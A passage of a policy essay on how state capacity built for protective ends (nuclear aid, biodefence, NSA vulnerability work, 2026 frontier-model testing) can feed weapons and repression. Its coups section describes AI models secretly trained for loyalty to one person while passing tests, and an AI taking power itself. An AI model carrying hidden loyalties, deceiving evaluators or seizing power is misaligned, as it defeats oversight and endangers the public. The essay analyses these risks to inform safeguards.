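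American agencies had little evidence to check his claims against. In the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, an August 1960 intelligence estimate, they admitted they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test ranges. They therefore reasoned partly from what they thought Soviet planners would want, and they disagreed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the figures for mid-1961 and show that the agency was already backing away from them in May of that year.

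| Date of estimate | Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| May 1961 | CIA | 50–100 | 200–400, but by mid-1964 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 | About 250 |

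The joint estimate of September 1961, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was still too high. According to figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the Soviets had four ICBMs that year and the Americans had 40. Even the Army and Navy had overestimated the Soviet count twelvefold, and the Air Force's figure was about 50 times the real one.

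Corona, a secret satellite programme, was the main reason for the correction. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, yielded more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The dispute still lasted another year because, as Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, analysts had to show that there were no undiscovered missile sites. One photograph can confirm that a site exists, but ruling out others requires pictures of every possible location. Clouds, failed launches and the size of Siberia left gaps in the coverage, and even in September 1961 the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little over half the most likely areas. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had meanwhile reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

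The doubt also helped people with budgets to defend. Until Corona, the armed services had almost sole charge of military intelligence. Bird and Bird note that the most exaggerated figures came from the service with the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles. It was still dissenting after the other agencies had agreed. Bird and Bird are former CIA analysts, so they have some interest in showing that their agency was right. However, the CIA's own figure of 150 was also far from the truth, and the agency lowered it only when it had better pictures.

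### Less fear, but no smaller force

The corrected estimate made the 1961 Berlin crisis less frightening. Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave the city, and Bird and Bird point out that the new estimate showed his supposed superiority to be false just as the confrontation was nearing its peak. American leaders could refuse his demand without believing that they had the weaker arsenal.

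It may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The September estimate credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. Once Khrushchev could no longer rely on ICBMs he did not have, he had more reason to move some of the shorter-range missiles closer to America, and in 1962 he sent them to Cuba.

The American build-up continued. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which the White House received shortly after 23 September 1961, described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program". Robert McNamara nevertheless proposed to increase America's ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967.

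Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on the false belief in a gap, but their figures fit that explanation poorly. The United States had 40 ICBMs when it learned the belief was false and more than 1,000 by 1965. About 96% therefore arrived afterwards, though some of those were already on order. An official testified in *Missile Hearings* (1961) that Kennedy had added 150 Minuteman missiles to the plan in March 1961 while dropping or postponing some others. More than three quarters of McNamara's fiscal 1963 request for these forces was to pay for decisions from earlier years.

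Even so, the March increase came after McNamara had casually remarked that the Russians probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that the next day's headlines announced the end of the missile gap and that the uproar reached the White House. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness, so it was awkward to learn so soon that the country was strong.

McNamara's memo shows how a plan can persist after the fear behind it has gone. He based the size of the force on the targets it might have to destroy in 1967. Soviet ICBM sites made up between a third and three fifths of those targets, including 400 to 1,100 in hardened shelters, although he conceded there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any. Satellites had established how many missiles the Soviets had in 1961, but planners could still assume the worst about how many they would have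 in 1967.

Good intelligence may still have kept the build-up smaller than it would otherwise have been. The armed services wanted 3,569 missiles by 1967, nearly twice McNamara's total. For fiscal 1963 the Air Force asked for 600 Minutemen in fixed shelters, and McNamara recommended 100. He was confident the United States would notice a larger Soviet effort in time to respond, so he proposed to expand the missile factories rather than buy all the missiles at once. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it could provoke an arms race. But his main argument against the services' plan was that the extra missiles would destroy few extra targets, and he could have made that argument without Corona's satellite photographs.

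### When the news is bad

In both American cases the truth was reassuring, but Sputnik shows what can happen when it isn't. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme before the launch. Afterwards he made the programme urgent, and the first American satellite followed within four months. The launch also prompted the government to start or accelerate about a dozen weapons programmes.

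These cases suggest that a government speeds up within months of learning it is behind, as the Americans did after Sputnik and the Soviets did during the war, but that one that learns it is ahead becomes less afraid and mostly keeps building anyway. This is less hopeful than the models in which a visible lead lets a state put more effort into safety. Four episodes, all of them reactions by the United States or the Soviet Union, are too few to establish a rule, and governments that quietly decided against a race have left fewer records to study.

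### Judging China's AI

In debates over Chinese AI, as in the missile gap, Americans are uncertain about what the rival has and what it is trying to build. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited the rivalry when it urged Congress to fund a race to AGI. Two years later Rendall and colleagues saw little sign that China was racing to superintelligence. Testing Chinese models could not settle that disagreement, because the tests would measure current ability and reveal little about intentions. Analysts in 1960 also had little evidence of Soviet intentions. They reasoned from Soviet strategy and production methods, and their forecasts for 1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers.

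Government testers can run any published Chinese model, which gives them far more direct evidence than those analysts got from photographing launch sites from orbit. Unpublished models are harder to assess. To show that China has no secret project, an agency would again have to prove a negative, this time by examining every large data centre rather than every railway line in Siberia. It could also have less time to react. McNamara could wait because missiles took about two years to build, but one country might overtake another in AI within months.

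The Air Force's record suggests that estimates of a rival should not come from those who gain from alarming ones. An office that hopes to run a national AI project, or a company that hopes to supply it, would benefit from a frightening assessment of China. Analysts whose budgets do not depend on the answer would be more believable, particularly if they published their range of uncertainty and any dissent, which the agencies circulated within government in 1961.

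Decisions made just before and after an estimate changed would be better evidence. For the missile gap, historians could compare what each service and McNamara's staff requested in the summer of 1961 with what they requested that autumn, counting new orders instead of deliveries. The new estimate restrained the build-up if requests fell most in the offices that received it first, but not if requests stayed the same and only their justifications changed.

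Researchers could do the same for AI if governments eventually release their assessments of China, with dates. They would need to know whether officials who learned that America's lead was larger than they had thought allowed more time for safety tests or found another reason to hurry. They would also need cases in which the lead turned out to be smaller. A government could make the test much clearer by writing down, before it commissions an assessment, which findings would lead it to slow down. The US government set no such condition for the Manhattan Project, though Rotblat had in effect set one for himself when he joined.

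## Protective programmes that fed weapons: nuclear aid, biodefence and software flaws

The Manhattan Project was meant to produce a bomb from the start, whereas people who fund AI testing worry that protective work will be diverted to weapons. The sceptic's second premise was that a state's AI skill and computing power flow to its armed forces and intelligence services. There is so far little evidence from AI itself for or against this premise, but nuclear power, the study of dangerous germs and computer security have much longer histories. In all three, governments built capacity for peaceful or defensive ends, and some of it went into weapons.

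### India's research reactor

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that countries with nuclear knowledge should share it for peaceful purposes. His programme, Atoms for Peace, trained foreign scientists, released technical papers and helped other countries get reactors. In 1956 Canada, with a similar aim, agreed to provide India with a research reactor, CIRUS. The United States supplied the heavy water, and the reactor started up in 1960. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

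The change of purpose took 18 years and went roughly as follows:

1. Foreign governments trained the staff. The United States alone trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists.
2. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no right to send inspectors.
3. India built its own plant for separating plutonium, which opened in 1964. The official purpose was to fuel future power stations.
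4. India's situation changed. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964.
5. India called its own test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada and the United States had warned beforehand that they would not accept this reading of the promise, but the original wording did not rule it out.

India stole nothing and, by its own interpretation, broke no agreement. A supplier waiting for a clear breach would have seen none before the day of the test, when India already had the people, the reactor and the plutonium.

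Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main suppliers began to coordinate their export rules. The United States waited until 1978 to require its customers to accept safeguards at all their nuclear sites, and the suppliers' group waited until 1992 (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*).

### How often civilian help led to weapons

Political scientists have studied whether India was typical. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also face security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. His data set, which is also the basis of *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), covers more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation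 signed between 1950 and 2000.

Even if Fuhrmann is right that nuclear agreements make attempts to get nuclear weapons more likely, such attempts are still rare. Miller counts 17 since 1954, which is fewer than one for every hundred agreements in Fuhrmann's data, so most agreements led to nothing dangerous.

It is harder to show that civilian help causes weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for such help, so its agreements could come before its weapons programme without causing it. Four critics answered Fuhrmann the following year in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had found that weapons become more likely when a country receives narrower help, such as bomb designs or the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. If only this kind of help is dangerous, a supplier can safely provide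 a good deal of training as long as it withholds those few items.

Miller disputes the conventional view more directly. He examined every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 to see whether those with power reactors were more likely to start pursuing weapons the following year. He then compared how often weapons programmes succeeded in countries with and without a civilian energy programme.

| Comparison | Without an energy programme | With one |
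|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The high rate in the middle row, 0.51% of 780 yearly records, comes from only four weapons programmes. One of the four was Iran's, which began while work on the country's power reactor was suspended because of its war with Iraq. Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, reactors raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, too little to distinguish from chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, countries with energy programmes were slightly less likely to seek weapons.

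With so few cases, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. The last row also depends on how North Korea is classified. It had a power reactor under construction for about a year before it got the bomb, and if it is counted as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50% for countries with a programme and about 29% for those without.

A funder may care more about how often a civilian programme came before a military one. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes and did not pursue weapons. Five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) pursued weapons after starting an energy programme, which is 15% of the 33. At that rate, civilian programmes do more harm than good overall if each one that comes before a weapons programme does more than 5.6 times as much harm as each of the others does good. A nuclear arsenal could easily do that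 much harm. But some of the five would probably have sought weapons even without reactors.

### Why power stations were hard to divert

Miller agrees that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political restraints offset this. The first is the risk of detection, because power stations are large and visible, depend on foreign firms that intelligence services can watch, and usually come with inspections. The second is the threat of sanctions, which could cost a government its nuclear electricity if it diverted its programme to weapons. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

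Countries that wanted a bomb could do better by hiding their programmes. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War stopped the work. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected the country to need a large reactor, preferably one for generating power.

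Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different kinds of aid. Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreement, including those for training and research reactors. Miller excluded research reactors because they are smaller and have different political vulnerabilities. CIRUS was a research reactor that generated no electricity India would have missed, and no inspectors visited it, so neither of Miller's restraints applied.

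A government's AI testing team is more like the CIRUS research reactor than a power station. It is small, its staff learn the most sensitive part of the technology, and the public would hardly notice if its purpose changed.

Dependence on suppliers could restrain some governments. Britain's AISI relies on American companies for early access to models and for some of its computing power. This makes its capacity fragile, but also harder to turn into a weapons programme that those companies or their government opposed. Foreign suppliers have much less power to restrain the United States. Miller attributes the nuclear restraints largely to policymakers who had worried about diversion since the 1940s and worked to prevent it. Without their work, the rate might have been well above 15%.

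### Germ warfare under civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but permits work for protective and peaceful purposes, and it created no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose official business was vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later estimated that the organisation had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

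Most of this was disguise rather than diversion, since the government set up Biopreparat with weapons in mind. But some of the initiative came from civilian scientists. Soviet genetics had not recovered from decades of political persecution, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, reportedly won money for modern biology by telling the leadership how it could be used for weapons. Diversion may therefore begin with underfunded scientists seeking military money, as well as with the military taking over peaceful research.

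Outsiders got their best evidence of the programme from an accident on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and his co-authors found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Farm animals had also died farther along the same line. The facility belonged to the army, not to Biopreparat.

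American intelligence agencies had suspected the truth since 1980, but Meselson considered the Soviet explanation plausible during the following decade. His team could not do its fieldwork until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility that year.

The secrecy also misled Soviet officials. Alibek believed for years that the Americans had also kept a germ weapons programme, though President Nixon had closed it in 1969. By his own account, he changed his mind only when he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections might have reassured him much earlier and removed one of his colleagues' justifications for their work, though the Soviet leadership had other reasons to refuse them.

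American defensive research was sometimes hard to recognise as defensive. The New York Times reported on 4 September 2001 that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials considered the work lawful because its purpose was to understand the threat. A foreign inspector would have found a bomb casing and a factory, and would have had to rely on the officials' word that both were for defence.

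### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of that article, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's biodefence institute in Maryland, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same institute who had spent much of his career on anthrax vaccines. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him.

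In *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Genetic similarities pointed towards a flask in Ivins's charge, but less conclusively than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee did not assess the non-scientific evidence, such as his unexplained late hours in the laboratory, so its report did not settle whether he was guilty.

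If the FBI was right, this was diversion by one trusted employee, which no leader ordered and no rule about the institute's mission could have stopped. The government responded to the attacks by greatly expanding biodefence, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs. That may still have been a good decision, because vaccines and faster detection protect millions of people. But the risk from insiders rises with the number of people who have access, and enlarging an AI testing team carries a smaller version of the same risk. An engineer who left with a dangerous model, or who remembered enough of the work, could misuse it without a laboratory.

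### From a secret flaw to WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers and also helps protect American ones. The two jobs conflict whenever the agency discovers a flaw in widely used software. It can tell the developer, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered exceptional intelligence with it.

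| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about 2012 | The NSA is using the flaw and has not told Microsoft |
| August 2016 | An unidentified group, the Shadow Brokers, begins to publish the NSA's hacking tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a repair, after a warning from the NSA |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack spreads to some 150 countries and disrupts at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts |
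| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack hits Ukraine and spreads to companies around the world |

The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian armed forces. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, though the attack also used methods other than EternalBlue. Microsoft's customers had 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, they would have had five years, and most would have replaced or updated their machines by then. The NSA gained intelligence by keeping the flaw secret, but hospitals and shipping companies paid for the damage after the agency lost the tool.

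The NSA still had a defensive mission, but its defenders had less influence over this flaw than its spies did until the agency feared it had lost control of the tool. A funder who paid only for the search for flaws would have had no say in what the NSA did with this one.

### The committee that decides which flaws to keep

The American government has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a committee from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA. The committee weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against the danger to the public, and reconsiders any flaw it keeps secret. The process existed while the NSA was using EternalBlue, but the White House did not publish full rules for it until November 2017, six months after WannaCry.

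The rules favour disclosure, and the committee includes departments with no interest in hacking. However, the NSA provides its secretariat, and agencies can exclude a flaw if an agreement with a partner restricts what they may reveal. The government does not publish how many flaws it keeps. In 2015 the NSA announced that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it found in products made or used in the United States, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

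A high percentage is less comforting when a single exception can do great harm. In 2015 EternalBlue was presumably among the other 9%, and it did more damage than hundreds of ordinary flaws could have done. Similarly, if one or two nuclear programmes account for most of the harm, a funder can't learn much from the share that stayed peaceful.

AI could also overwhelm the committee. The government reported 39 flaws to manufacturers in 2023, the first year for which it published a count. People from ten agencies can discuss a few dozen flaws carefully. If AI models found thousands, the committee would need a general rule. Whether that rule was to tell the manufacturer at once or to keep the flaw secret until somebody objected would matter far more than the decision on any single flaw.

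### The weakened standard

The NSA has also weakened another agency's protective work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses CAISI, writes encryption standards that companies and governments rely on. In 2006 it approved four methods for producing the random numbers that encryption needs, including one that the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever designed this method could have built in a secret way to predict its results, but NIST left it in the standard.

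Citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then advised against using the method and removed it from the standard the following year. The weakness may also have helped other spies. In 2015 the American company Juniper found that intruders had altered the software in its security equipment, and researchers traced part of the change to a version of the same method.

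Outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 thought the institute had relied too heavily on the NSA. They advised it to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST had too few experts of its own to argue with the agency, so the NSA could introduce a flaw through a respected civilian body. More competence at NIST would have made this diversion harder, which is evidence against the sceptic's view that all state capacity ends up serving the secretive agencies.

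### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the NSA a central part in testing frontier models. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the scheme works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can hack or defend computers.
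2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen important systems.

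The executive order rules out any compulsory licence. Developers decide when to release a model, and the government has no veto, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. WilmerHale adds that the earlier testing arrangements between developers and the Commerce Department had no classified component run by national security agencies.

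A separate framework was to contain the detailed terms of access. The administration finalised it in August and reviewed it with AI companies at the White House, but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Public knowledge of it comes mostly from leaks. Sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, which developers do not release for download, and that it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".

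### Its safeguards against diversion

The order was meant to improve security, and several of its terms would make diversion harder.

| Safeguard | What the order or the reported framework provides | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Access is subject to "use" requirements | The public cannot read them, and the order does not itself forbid using a model for attacks |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days | Agencies may be able to buy the model afterwards |
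| Protection against theft and insiders | Insider-risk rules, high-security storage and detailed access logs | Nobody has said who will check the logs |
| The developer's consent | Taking part is voluntary | The government has other ways to put pressure on a company |
| Independent check | None in the order | The NSA's director helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it |
| Separation of defence from attack | None in the order | The NSA does both |

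The measures against theft and insiders respond to the dangers that the anthrax letters and the Shadow Brokers exposed. Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the models during the review, but did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. On that reading, the limit would slow a company's internal use of an untested model but would not restrain the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a government store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could itself attract attackers.

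India's promise about CIRUS shows why the unpublished limits on use matter. If the framework allows models only for "security purposes", an agency could describe an attack on a foreign network as security. A clear rule would list permitted tests and forbid operations against real targets. The companies that attended the August meetings know which kind of rule they accepted, but the public does not.

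### Three days later

On 5 June the president signed a second document with a different purpose. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to adopt AI faster in intelligence and warfare, to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and to set up shared exchanges of AI models and data. It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, holds commanders responsible for civil liberties, and forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which was already illegal.

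The 30-day limit therefore offers little protection. The government may have to return a model it was testing, but the armed forces and intelligence services are under orders to acquire the same model quickly by other means. The NSA could learn during a test what a model is good at, and then buy it for that purpose. This isn't diversion in the strict sense, since the memorandum openly funds military use.

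The memorandum also weakens the restraint that Miller found in nuclear power. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system on which the agencies' missions depend. Agencies must generally cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The government has a sensible reason to prevent shutdowns, because soldiers could die if a supplier disabled their equipment during a battle. But preventing them also leaves suppliers unable to stop the misuse of their products.

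Anthropic's experience suggests how much pressure a reluctant company may face, and a developer that has seen it may well volunteer for testing. The Pentagon classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it from contracts because the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. On 12 June, ten days after the order promised a voluntary scheme, the commerce secretary directed Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its models. To comply, the company suspended access for every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

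The NSA is reportedly already using Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking, although Anthropic had offered it to selected institutions to help them build defences, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, adds that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model. Anthropic evidently knows that the agency uses Mythos, so this may not breach their agreement. Still, an agency that carries out attacks now has a tool that most recipients got for defence, and the agency's director now decides which models the government should see early.

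The director has a conflict of interest in that decision. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws is dangerous if attackers get it and valuable to the NSA's own hackers. Lowering the threshold would give the government more such models before anyone else outside the company had them. The director might set the same threshold for purely protective reasons, and nobody outside the process could tell which motive was behind it.

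### What happens to the flaws

Testing a model's hacking ability can reveal previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. The order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find such flaws and coordinate their repair. The White House has also launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate cyber defence that uses AI, The Next Web reported. With these measures, the order does more for defence than any American policy did in the years of EternalBlue.

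However, the order does not require the NSA to tell the clearinghouse about a flaw it finds while testing a model. The flaw might go to the committee that reviews such cases, or it might escape review, because the government gets access to the models under nondisclosure terms and the committee's rules exempt flaws covered by an agreement that restricts disclosure. Officials may never use that gap, but one sentence in the framework could close it by requiring testers to report every flaw to the manufacturer within a fixed time.

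### Who could check

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that nonprofit research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, so they could judge a model without fear of losing a customer. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, so although they could catch a bad test, they would be less likely to object if the military used a model for attacks.

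Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". This would separate the testers from the hackers. The case of the weakened standard suggests that this works only if the agency has enough experts to disagree with the NSA. CAISI, the obvious candidate, has been losing staff.

Secrecy would make a bad test harder to detect. The Microsoft researchers found the weakness in NIST's standard because they could read the standard. Nobody outside a small group can check a classified benchmark that way. But publishing every test would help developers train their models to pass and might give attackers ideas. The terms of access need much less secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework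 behind closed doors* (2026). The White House could publish the limits on use without revealing any test questions, and an inspector from outside the NSA could then compare those limits with the access logs.

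## Surveillance and the concentration of power

A government can also use its AI capacity against its own citizens. Rulers have long used new technology to identify their opponents, but they needed many people to read letters, make arrests and guard the palace. Any of those people could refuse, work slowly or warn the victims.

Thorough surveillance used to take a great many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers, together about one for every 60 of the country's 16 million people. Even a force of that size did not save the government. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities had thousands of armed men ready but let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall fell a month later.

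A more recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, various commanders had refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse. A president whose soldiers were machines might not have faced such refusals.

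### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also published by Forethought. They describe three mechanisms.

- **Open loyalty.** AI systems and autonomous weapons replace officials and soldiers, and a leader has them built to obey him alone. A head of state could do this openly and call it a security measure.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company, or a hacker, trains a model to serve one person while behaving normally in tests. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. An army that later used these models would unknowingly be arming the plotter.
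- **Exclusive access.** A few people control models far better than anyone else's and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons. This is most likely if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large one.

Government competence affects each of these differently. Adoption makes open loyalty possible by giving a leader a robot army to command. A secret national project could give a few officials exclusive access. But finding a secret loyalty takes skilled testers, and Davidson and his co-authors want more technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. They also want the armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

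Replacing commanders who might refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that always obey can make the order much more likely to be carried out. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a president needs ten commanders to carry out such an order, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems replace seven of them, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%.

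The AI systems might be trained to refuse such orders, but seven copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the president would face one decision instead of seven. The model would have to refuse 79% of the time to be as strong a check as the seven officers it replaced, each of whom refused only 20% of the time. A model could perhaps be that reliable, but somebody would have to train it that way and stop the president from replacing it with one that obeyed.

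### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is most convincing for a leader who already holds office, because he can order the systems, choose who controls them and classify the details. An outsider would have to steal or corrupt them. The argument is also stronger when AI replaces soldiers and police than when it replaces other public employees. Obedient AI systems in a tax office would make a government more efficient and perhaps more oppressive, but they could not use physical force against a parliament.

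Forethought argues that existing checks are weakest in military, intelligence and police work, which is often secret. Contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how agencies use their models, and legislatures often lack the access and staff to investigate. The slowness of large bureaucracies has also protected people from governments that wanted to do too much at once. With AI, a government could search everyone's records cheaply enough to prosecute political enemies on a scale that was never practical.

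The full version of the argument holds only if AI can do these jobs reliably without human staff. Nobody can rehearse a coup at full scale, so a leader might discover only once it had started that a weapon confuses one side's vehicles with the other's. But he doesn't need to replace everyone. If AI did the work of the informers and analysts, he would still need soldiers, but fewer people would know what he was planning.

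The argument also assumes that the plotters can control their AI. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that someone staging such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a badly aligned system could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, though people who attempt coups have often misjudged their allies. Better research on controlling AI removes this deterrent. As Forethought notes, a perfectly aligned AI that loyally served a coup leader would still be catastrophic.

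### Facial recognition in China

Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so the best evidence concerns surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines Chinese government purchases of facial recognition. It combines almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest, taken from a database of news reports.

Local governments bought more facial recognition, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area. It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with the most unrest also bought the most equipment. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside local officials' control. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that usually favoured protest led to less of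 it.

This is good but indirect evidence that the technology helped to suppress protest. A city that buys cameras may also tighten control in other ways, and a city that censors the news more effectively would appear to have fewer protests.

Companies that won a contract for facial recognition also benefited. They produced about 49% more software in the two years afterwards, including products for private customers, and became more likely to export. The economists conclude that the technology can protect the regime while the regime's spending can improve the technology. A government that buys surveillance therefore also makes the industry that supplies it more capable, and other governments can buy that industry's products.

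The study covers technology from the 2010s, when governments still needed human police to make arrests. It supports the claim that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more effective, but it cannot show what would happen if a government no longer needed human police.

### What the Stasi left behind

Surveillance can do lasting harm even after the government that ordered it falls. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch measured this harm in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi's district offices differed in how eagerly they recruited informers, so neighbouring counties across a district border could have very different numbers of them. In the 1980s informers made up about 0.4% of the population in the average county, but the share ranged from roughly 0.1% to 1%.

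Comparing these neighbours let the economists separate the effect of spying from that of living in a poorer or more rebellious region. After reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The comparison would be misleading if the district governments had also differed in other ways that mattered years later, but this is less likely because East Germany was highly centralised.

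AI surveillance might damage trust less than human informants do, because a camera gives people no reason to suspect their neighbours. It could still make people afraid to speak openly. It would also involve fewer people who might feel guilty or disclose what they had seen, so the public might find out about it later or not at all.

### The Church Committee

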